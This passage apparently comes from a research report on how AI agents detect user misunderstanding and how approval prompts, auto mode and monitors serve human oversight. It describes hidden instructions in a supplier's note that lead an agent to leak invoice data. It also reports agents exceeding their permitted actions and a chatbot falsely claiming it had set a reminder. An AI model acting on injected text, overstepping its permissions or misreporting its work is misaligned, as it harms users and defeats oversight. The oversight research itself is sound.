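The rule counts a score of at least 0.72 as a repetition. Prompts that share fewer than two words score zero, and the rule skips greetings, thanks and short agreements. The researchers set the threshold from a pilot study in which they checked candidate pairs by hand. They report no error rate for the rule.

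The travel task shows how such a rule can both raise false alarms and miss real confusion. Suppose the user writes "Find a weekend trip to Lisbon" and later, with Lisbon settled, "Find a weekend trip to Porto". If the rule removes only "a" and "to", the two prompts score about 0.81, so it counts the Porto request as a repetition although the user has started a new task. "Book the Saturday one", the message that leads to the double booking, shares no words with the first request, so it scores zero and the rule misses it.

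To find requests for clarification, the researchers trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to label individual messages. One label covers trouble with the subject, as in "what does this term mean", and the other covers trouble with the AI's reply, as in "I don't get your answer". The analysis uses only the second label. This suits a study of how AI writes, but it would suit an agent less well. A user booking a trip who asks "What does a hold mean?" is asking about the subject, and may lose the trip without the answer.

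The DistilBERT classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.971 on examples it was not trained on. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. But the score probably overstates how well the classifier detects trouble. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,160 (78 per cent) of the 1,482 examples of trouble with a reply, while all 4,248 examples of messages with no clarification came from real users. The classifier could therefore have scored well partly by learning to tell GPT-5.5's writing from people's. Separate classifiers for what the user was trying to do had much lower F1 scores, 0.723 for finance and 0.701 for health.

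With that caution, the type of task made a clear difference. The table gives odds ratios, which compare conversations with a given aim to those without it, after adjusting for topic, AI provider and features of the text. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of the behaviour were twice as high in conversations with that aim. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

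| What the user wanted | Repeated prompt, finance | Clarification, finance | Repeated prompt, health | Clarification, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific piece of information | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Research across several sources | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22* |
| To learn about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99* | 1.31 |
| To have something carried out or automated | 0.91* | 0.78* | 2.40 | 1.59* |

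The requests in the bottom row come closest to delegation, but they were rare and their results are mixed. The AI mostly answered questions in these finance and health chats, so they offer little guidance on how users behave when an agent is spending their money in the background.

Long replies were not consistently harder to follow. In finance, users asked for clarification less often as replies got longer if the replies had little content, but more often if they were dense. Users also asked for clarification more often once text made of short words and sentences became long. An agent can't prevent confusion just by keeping its updates short.

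In finance, conversations with Gemini had about four times the odds of a repeated prompt compared with conversations with ChatGPT. Wang, Bilal and Zaman warn against using this to judge the models, because users chose which one to use. The difference suggests that a normal rate of rephrasing in one product may be unusual in another, so a designer would have to set any threshold separately for each.

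The labels record what people typed, but nobody tested what those people had understood. Wang, Bilal and Zaman describe the labels as signs of difficulty that still need checking against established measures. They also cite a study of nearly 3,000 interactions with a virtual assistant, in which Freeman and Beaver found that people restated requests even when the assistant had apparently understood them. A travel user who writes "Lisbon, but leaving on Saturday" might not have noticed the purchase, or might just be narrowing the search.

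### Confusion, correction and dissatisfaction

A user who is confused and a user who is complaining may both rephrase a request, but they need different replies. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that searches records of past agent sessions for dissatisfied users. It then looks for the error in the agent's instructions, documents or tool descriptions that caused the trouble. To find the users, it gives a language model a prompt that defines eight signals. The prompt separates three kinds of message that are easy to mix up:

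| Signal in TRACE | What the user is doing | Example from the travel task |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Saying that the agent is wrong or supplying the right answer | "No, I said Saturday" |
| Conversational repair | Redirecting an agent that misunderstood them | "By weekend I meant Saturday to Monday" |
| Clarification request | Asking for an explanation because they are confused | "What do you mean, confirmed?" |

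The other signals are failed tool calls, repetition, negative sentiment, drift away from the user's original aim, and giving up on the session.

Of the messages in the table, only "What do you mean, confirmed?" openly expresses confusion. A user who writes "No, I said Saturday" may know what the agent bought and object to it, or may think the Friday trip is only a suggestion. An agent that recognises the correction therefore still has to work out what the user thinks has happened.

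TRACE merges the categories into a single final verdict. It multiplies the model's confidence in each signal by a weight: 1.0 for corrections, 0.8 for repair, clarification and repetition, and 0.5 for negative sentiment. If the highest result reaches 0.7, the system passes the session on for diagnosis. Negative sentiment alone cannot reach that threshold, which helps prevent the system from mistaking distress for something else. But a confused user and a user with a justified complaint both count as dissatisfied, so a detector of comprehension gaps would need to use the individual labels.

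It is unclear how reliable those labels are. Zhao and colleagues tested detection on 75 artificial sessions, 60 with a dissatisfied user and 15 without. TRACE classified all of them correctly, but so did the same kind of model when simply asked whether the user was dissatisfied. They scored only this yes-or-no answer, so the test did not measure whether the model can tell confusion from correction. Each of the 60 dissatisfied sessions contained an error planted in the agent's sources, and none tested what happens when the user is mistaken, as the travel user is.

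### Instructions that assume something false

Some instructions assume something about the state of the task. "Don't book anything until I've decided" assumes that the agent hasn't booked anything yet. If the agent has already bought a Friday trip, this instruction is stronger evidence of a gap in the user's understanding than a question or a rephrased request, because the agent can check the assumption against the receipt. The user could know about the purchase and mean any further bookings, but that is a less natural reading.

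O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched chat logs for false assumptions about what a chatbot can do. The logs recorded anonymous users' conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. Because the chatbot's configuration is public, the researchers knew that it could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, and that a user who wrote "look at this website" was asking for something impossible.

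Researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations containing Python code, then read the 754 candidates left after removing duplicates and unsuitable cases. In 450 of these, at least one prompt assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked. The most common was internet access (221 conversations), followed by calculation (85) and running code (84). The screening may have missed some misconceptions, so these counts are not estimates of how common misconceptions are.

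The approach works only when the wording is clear. In an earlier round, raters labelled 11 kinds of misconception and agreed only moderately. For example, they could not agree whether someone who asks if a program "works" expects the chatbot to run it. Agreement improved after the list was narrowed to eight kinds that leave plain traces. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then did about as well as the human raters on 30 conversations. It found 19 of the 23 labels that most of the raters had applied and added five that they had not. So a language model can probably spot many false assumptions in an agent's log, provided it has an accurate record to compare them with.

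Even a clearly worded message leaves doubt about what the user believes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a user may ask for something impossible to see what happens, or paste in a homework assignment without thinking about what the chatbot can do. Logs also rarely show how a belief changes. Five users typed "clear", apparently to reset the conversation, then moved on to something else. They may have noticed that the command did nothing, or believed from then on that the chatbot had forgotten everything. When a user ends a conversation, the log doesn't show whether they were satisfied or had given up.

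Some misconceptions stayed hidden because the chatbot responded as if it could do what the user asked. One user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one, although it could not set reminders. If the user believed it, they had no reason to write anything further. Explicit refusals appeared in 63 per cent of the conversations in which users wanted images or other non-text output, but in only 25 per cent of those in which users expected internet access. The image requests came from 62 internet addresses, none of which was used for such a request in a second conversation. The web requests came from 144 addresses, and 26 of those were used for another web request in a second conversation. Users may have learned from failures they could see. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that people who got an obvious refusal may have stopped using the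 chatbot, which would remove them from the log.

That chatbot's abilities were fixed, but the state of an agent's task changes with every step, so the agent has to compare each instruction with an up-to-date record. This comparison would not catch "Book the Saturday one", because nothing in the wording is false. The agent should therefore also check whether the result would fit the recorded goal of one weekend. If the user adds "instead", that suggests they know about the Friday trip but expect to be able to swap it, although it is non-refundable.

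A user may tell the agent to do something it has already done. If they write "Book the Friday one" after the purchase, they probably believe that the agent is still waiting. But they may want a second ticket for a friend, or the app may have wrongly shown them an error, as in the Codex episode that Yan describes. In every case, following the order literally would cost another $385.

### Late reversals and short commands after an absence

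A late reversal is an instruction to undo something the user seemed to have accepted. "Cancel the Friday trip", sent the next morning, may mean either that the user has only just found out about the purchase or that their plans have changed. Timing helps to distinguish the two. A message sent a minute after the bank's card alert suggests surprise, while one sent three days after the user opened the confirmation suggests a change of mind. The signal comes too late to prevent the purchase, but it is still useful because a user who has just discovered one purchase may not know about the standing permission that allowed it, which the agent could use again.

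Suppose the agent placed a 24-hour hold on the Friday trip instead of buying it, and the user comes back after 30 hours and types "Go ahead". The user may think the trip is still reserved, or they may have read an email on their phone saying the hold had lapsed and decided to pay whatever the trip now costs. A command this short fits almost any belief about the task, as does a yes to an approval prompt. Wang, Bilal and Zaman's rule would skip "Go ahead" as a short agreement.

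The length of the absence matters less than what changed during it. A week away is harmless if nothing happened, but an agent can spend $385 in ten minutes. The agent can use its own log to list which entries in the standard have changed since the user's last message. If none have, "Go ahead" probably means what it appears to mean.

Only reasoning and individual incidents, such as the Codex one, suggest that reversals, repeated orders and short commands are signs of confusion. Rephrasing has been examined in a large study, but these behaviors have not, and even that study did not measure understanding. Designers should treat these behaviors as reasons to check the record, not as proof that a user is confused.

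### Users who do not know that they are confused

These signals may all be absent when a user is confidently wrong, because that user has no reason to ask a question, rephrase anything or complain. The travel user who believes that the agent is waiting, for example, can read the two options and close the laptop without showing any confusion.

Abbaschian puts this case at the centre of an account of misunderstanding that draws on nine fields, from linguistics to engineering. On this account, a misunderstanding is a difference between what one party meant and what the other took them to mean. The difference matters if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion, which is close to the next-decision test. A misunderstanding can then be in one of three states:

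- **Undetected:** the user believes that the agent is waiting, and neither side notices the mistake.
- **Detected but unresolved:** the user sees two charges and asks why, and the agent replies only that both purchases were authorised.
- **Detected and resolved:** the agent explains the standing permission, and the user now knows what it allows.

Whether a misunderstanding exists and whether anyone can detect it are separate matters. Abbaschian describes a detector that estimates the probability of a misunderstanding from everything observable so far, and reports one when that probability passes a threshold. The account doesn't put numbers on any of this, but Bayes' rule shows how much a single message can contribute:

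odds of a gap after the message = odds before it × Pr(message | gap) / Pr(message | no gap)

If users with a gap in understanding were three times as likely as other users to ask "What is it doing?", the question would triple the odds that the user asking it has a gap. The more reasons other users have to ask it, the weaker the evidence becomes. If both groups are equally likely to write "Looks good", or to write nothing, the agent learns nothing from either. Lowering the threshold for flagging users does not help, because it flags more users without separating the two groups, and a larger share of those flags will be false when gaps are rarer.

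Abbaschian points out that a large misunderstanding may produce obvious contradictions, while a small but important one can leave the conversation looking normal. A user would probably notice at once if the agent booked a trip to Lima by mistake, but might not notice whether it had held a trip or bought it, because the status messages may differ by only one word.

People can also appear to agree while talking about different things. Abbaschian cites an analysis of about 13,000 expressions from conversations between pairs of people working from slightly different maps. When one map showed more copies of a landmark than the other, the speakers could seem to agree on which one they meant when they did not. Abbaschian calls the result only suggestive, because a language model did the labelling. The travel user could have the same problem after the double booking if they write "Add the Lisbon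 trip to my calendar" without knowing that there are two.

People may be especially reluctant to speak up when they are talking to a machine. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, which Abbaschian describes, participants talked with a conversational agent. Some read its words as text and others heard a person speak them, and only some knew that a machine had produced them. Participants initiated fewer repairs when they used text, and fewer still when they knew the words came from a machine. Today's agents are far more capable, so the size of the effect may have changed. But most people use agents through text and know they are dealing with a machine. A session without repairs is therefore weak evidence that the user has understood.

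Abbaschian notes that the evidence is best for misunderstandings that someone corrected and worst for those that nobody noticed. A detector trained on repairs and complaints will mostly learn to recognise users who already know that something is wrong. The users who most need help will be missing from its training examples or wrongly included as people who understood.

Gaze tracking and physiological sensors don't depend on what the user chooses to type, but they don't directly measure understanding. Wang, Bilal and Zaman mention both as established ways of studying mental effort, though they say the equipment is hard to deploy at scale. They report no accuracy figure for either, and a figure for mental effort would not show how well the method detects false beliefs about a task. An eye tracker could usefully show that the travel user never looked at the purchase confirmation. But a user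 who looked at it may still not have understood it, since some of Sarter and Woods's pilots missed a change on a display they were looking at. A calm user with a false belief may also show no sign of mental effort.

The table lists each signal, its main alternative explanations, and the easiest way to follow it up. Most of the checks start with the agent's records, so they require little or no effort from the user.

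| Signal | What else could cause it | Cheapest follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the agent's activity: "What is it doing?" | The agent is slow; the user is curious or checking routinely | Answer with the current step and any purchase so far, then see whether the next instruction fits |
| A rephrased request: "Lisbon, but leaving on Saturday" | The user is narrowing the search or starting a new one | Compare the two requests and say what the agent has already done about the first |
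| An instruction that assumes something false: "Don't book until I've decided" | The user means future bookings or is wording it loosely | Compare the assumption with the receipts and report any mismatch before acting |
| An order for something already done: "Book the Friday one" | The user wants a second ticket or saw a false error | Look for a matching purchase and, if there is one, ask whether the user wants another |
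| A late reversal: "Cancel the Friday trip" | Plans have changed | Check when the user opened the confirmation, and mention the permission behind the purchase |
| A short command after an absence: "Go ahead" | The user has followed events by email or decided in advance | List what has changed since their last message and mention anything that affects the command |
| No message at all | The user understands, is away or has chosen not to look | The log cannot settle it; before a step that the agent cannot undo, ask the user |

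## Why an approval is weak evidence of understanding

A user may hold a false belief without showing it, so the agent has to ask before taking a step it cannot undo. Most products do this with an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action. Many then treat a click on "allow" as informed agreement.

An approval records a user's decision, but users with very different beliefs can make the same decision. Suppose the travel user had never given the standing permission, and the agent asked "Allow payment of $385?" before buying the Friday trip. The log would look the same whether the user clicked "allow" knowing that the trip was non-refundable, thinking that the payment was a deposit to hold the trip, or out of habit after a morning of approving requests without reading them.

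### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest source of evidence on what people approve is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a careful reader would have approved most of them too. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do object when they have something to discuss. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates isn't a direct measure of attention.

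A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. An automatic check that Anthropic had built for Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved, but it let through 6 that testers had refused.

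Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous commands appeared. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

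Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures to announce that the automatic check would replace manual approval as the default on most of its paid plans. Some testers may also have recognised the command as dangerous and approved it anyway because the files were not theirs. The experiment shows that the prompts gave little protection, but we can't tell how many testers misunderstood them, because Anthropic didn't record what testers thought the command would do, only what they clicked.

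Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much evidence an approval provides. The testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. If they approved ordinary commands at the 97 per cent rate of real users, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89, which barely changes them. A refusal multiplies the odds by 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5. These numbers mix testers with real users and concern dangerous commands, not false beliefs, but a designer who logs approvals and refusals should give them different weights.

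People describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The practitioners may be more careful when their own code is at stake, or they may overrate themselves, as Sarter and Woods's pilots appeared to do.

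### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

If approving a prompt shows little attention, it would be easy to assume that turning prompts off shows even less. Usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points the other way. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

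Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them, and that some of the change may only reflect people getting round to changing a setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. People who found the agent hard to supervise may also have given up long before their 750th session.

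The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That is fair in absolute terms, since the rise is four percentage points and most turns still run without interruption. But the rise is enough to show that a user who gives few approvals hasn't necessarily stopped paying attention.

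An interruption is probably better evidence of attention than an approval, because the user has to notice something first. Whether it also shows understanding depends on why the user interrupted. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of them, and reacting to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. A user who stops an agent because it seems stuck may not know what it has already changed.

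### Too many prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) looked for its consequences in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or known flaws. The paper attributes the problems in 105 reports partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to proceed without review, often by switching on "YOLO mode". The counts come from public reports, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

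Zhong and colleagues argue that users accept this risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This explanation fits Anthropic's report that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

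A click on "always allow" is even weaker evidence than a single approval, because it covers actions the user has not seen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to search a sales folder for prices. The user allows the search tool permanently, and the agent later uses it to search the whole home directory without asking. The travel user's $400 permission has the same weakness. Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. The 16 people in their study granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under ordinary prompts. This shows that people will use the narrower choices, but the study is too small to show much about safety.

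Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the agent's instructions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

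| How the group gave permission | Average prompts per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decided every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most excess actions. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133. Setting a rule may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test this. The study lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show the fatigue that builds up over weeks, and Yan recruited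 some of the third group separately, so comparisons with that group are not fully randomised.

These approvals also aren't all mistakes. One of the excess actions added $12 of travel insurance to a booking, and a participant could have understood that and wanted the insurance.

### Prompts that show a command instead of its effect

Zhong and colleagues identify uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of the 290 reports, though some of those reports also involved automatic approval. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked permission to run a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to read this small program to find out that it would change one word.

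Short commands can hide even more. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. Even a programmer who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from the command what that code will do. Paying more attention helps when the problem is fatigue, but not when the prompt leaves out the necessary information, so a designer needs to know which problem users have.

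Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who decided every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excess actions, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. This comparison doesn't show that the wording helped, because the studies differ in almost everything else. Yan's participants saw 18 varied prompts, seven of which they had reason to refuse, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones.

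A plain description also has to be true. An agent that is mistaken about what it is deleting, as Davidov's was, will repeat the mistake in the approval prompt, so the description should come from a record of the files, recipients and payments the action will affect.

### Approving the last step of a forbidden task

Sometimes even an accurate description of the next action doesn't show the user that it is harmful, because what makes it harmful happened earlier. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail, people ask the wrong question about why* argues that a record can contain dozens of approvals without showing what the approved actions lead to.

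*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

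One proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen that connects the next action to its history. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the next one. In one example, it says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

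The statement comes from a monitor that records the commands the agent runs and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor marks it as descended from every file used to make it and from those files' own sources, so copying or renaming the invoice data doesn't remove the connection. If part of the history is missing, the monitor reports that it can't determine whether the action is allowed.

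Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces, and each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
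| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | The description and the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | All of that, plus the user's restrictions and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

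Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger, which reorganised the facts. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. If their statistical model is right, the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that interval, which includes zero. They estimate that reorganising the facts improved comprehension by 5.1 points, but that interval also includes zero, running from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 14.8.

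In this study, an approval was stronger evidence that a request was safe when people had more information. People with the conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of safe ones, so an approval multiplied the odds that a request was unsafe by 0.60 (0.550 / 0.917). People with the ledger still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, compared with 85.8% of safe ones, which gives a multiplier of 0.28. They also took twice as long over each decision as people with the conventional prompt and reported a much higher workload, 43.0 against 27.3 on a standard 100-point scale. A product that showed the ledger for every action would probably tire its users.

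The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Users of the log and users of the ledger each approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much. They did not register their analysis in advance. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of all requests would be malicious, so people could more easily fall into the habit of clicking "allow". The screen also depends on its monitor, which caught 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A user would have received no warning about most of the other 13. The study did not test a confident but incorrect statement of the effect, which might be worse than no statement.

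### The dispute over automatic approval

Researchers and companies broadly agree that repeatedly asking users to click "allow" works badly, but they disagree about what should replace it. Anthropic's auto mode takes most of the decisions away from the user. An automatic check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. Brandwine of Amazon, which also sells AI agents, similarly argued that people are inconsistent, so having a person approve each decision "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (reported in CXM, 2026).

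Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference supports the experiment's result, but a model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

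The automatic check can also mistake a user's request for broader consent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

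Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want to redesign oversight so that people can do it well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that relying on agents erodes the attention and skill people need to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which a more capable system leaves its operator less practised and so less prepared for the rare emergency. If removing prompts means users intervene less, they may become worse at intervening when the automatic check fails.

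Their proposals include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related changes for a single review, and planting known errors to see whether the user catches them. They also propose that organisations schedule breaks and have people regularly do the task without AI. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

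Mitchell and colleagues also warn against training agents on approvals. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about permission systems that learn from users, since a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

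In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh place more of the responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. (Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent support.) They argue that to oversee an agent effectively, users need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, control it and be able to step in. Companies tend to provide a way to step in but neglect the knowledge and visibility that make it useful, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. Users can then become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real means of preventing. An approval in the log makes it easier to blame them, because it seems to show that they agreed.

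Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why a single check of the result may not be enough either. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and by chance its answer fell within the permitted error. The researchers noticed this only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks for matters that need no human judgement, and Anthropic wants users to be able to see what an agent is doing and redirect it. Zhong and colleagues offer a compromise for files, in which the agent makes provisional changes and the user reviews their actual effects once at the end. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it itself. In the other 3, the changes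 stayed provisional until the user could review them. This approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable trip or leaking a password.

The main disagreement is about how well people would do with better approval prompts. Anthropic compared its automatic check with people reading raw commands, which is how Claude Code worked but is a low standard for human review. Hossain and colleagues gave people much better information, but in short sessions where every second request was bad. None of these studies tests well-designed prompts over weeks of work in which danger is rare. For now, the evidence favours automatic checks for commands that almost nobody would want, such as wiping a drive. People reading prompts do badly on these commands, and the right answer doesn't depend on who the user is.

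The Lisbon double booking is different because the user had authorised both purchases, and only they know whether they want the second trip. The agent has to ask, but "Allow payment of $360?" leaves out the one fact the user is missing. A yes is much better evidence of understanding if the agent instead asks, "You already own a non-refundable Friday trip for the same weekend. Buy this one too?" The user may still click yes without reading, so for a larger purchase the agent could ask them to say in their own words what they are about to own.

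## Asking questions during the task

A designer can find out what a user believes by asking about the state of the task and comparing the answer with the record. Human factors researchers call such a question a probe. "What is the status of the Friday trip?" is a probe because the answer can be checked against the receipt, unlike a yes to "Is everything clear?"

Researchers have tested pilots, drivers and hospital staff this way for decades. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 tools, drawing on 14 reviews that cover at least 477 studies. It found the strongest evidence for probes, especially a method called SAGAT.

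### Freezing the task

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict and hides the displays, so the participant cannot look up the answers. The experimenter then asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each answer is marked right or wrong against what experts with full knowledge of the situation would say.

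To use SAGAT on the travel agent, a tester would pause the agent just after it buys the Friday trip, cover the screen and ask the user whether the trip is booked. A user who thinks the agent is waiting will say no.

Moens and colleagues warn that people often simplify the method and weaken it. They recommend that experimenters:

- give participants three to five practice runs;
- wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes;
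- choose the moments at random, with at least two or three freezes in each session;
- ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze and finish within two minutes;
- report the results for each freeze and each level separately.

Researchers can't freeze a real flight or surgery, so they mostly use SAGAT in simulators. An agent is easier to freeze because its software can stop between steps. But a price may still change or a reservation hold may expire while the user is answering. A tester can avoid this by using a simulated booking site.

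### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, which the participant can put off until they have time, and records whether the answer is right and how long it took. Since the participant can look things up, much of the information comes from the response time. A quick answer suggests that they already knew the answer or knew where to look. Sarter and Woods used a simpler, related method when they questioned pilots during quiet periods of a simulated flight.

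The choice between SAGAT and SPAM depends on whether users would check the display before acting. Rushby's forgetful pilot always looked at the light first, so a false belief did no harm, and SPAM would be a fair test of such a person. But a travel user who thinks the agent is waiting has no reason to look for a receipt. A SPAM question would prompt them to look, and they might find the receipt in five seconds and score well. SAGAT more closely measures the belief they would have acted on. SPAM is still useful for testing whether the screen makes the facts easy to find. Its response times mean little once users are away from the screen, because a slow reply to a phone notification may only mean that they were at lunch.

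Both methods disturb the task. SAGAT pauses it, while SPAM gives the participant a second one. According to Moens and colleagues, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, but 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. However, one study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. Some participants also dislike SAGAT's pauses, even if their performance doesn't suffer.

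Sarter and Woods also objected in 1995 that stopping people to question them may change the awareness the experimenter wants to measure. A question can remind people of facts they know but aren't using, like the inert knowledge some pilots had in the cockpit study. A wrong answer almost certainly means the user lacks the fact, but a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding because the question itself may have reminded the user.

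### What the validation studies found

The most favourable figures for SAGAT come from its creator. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) examined how often each method detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between two displays or between novices and experts. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM's rate was 64 per cent.

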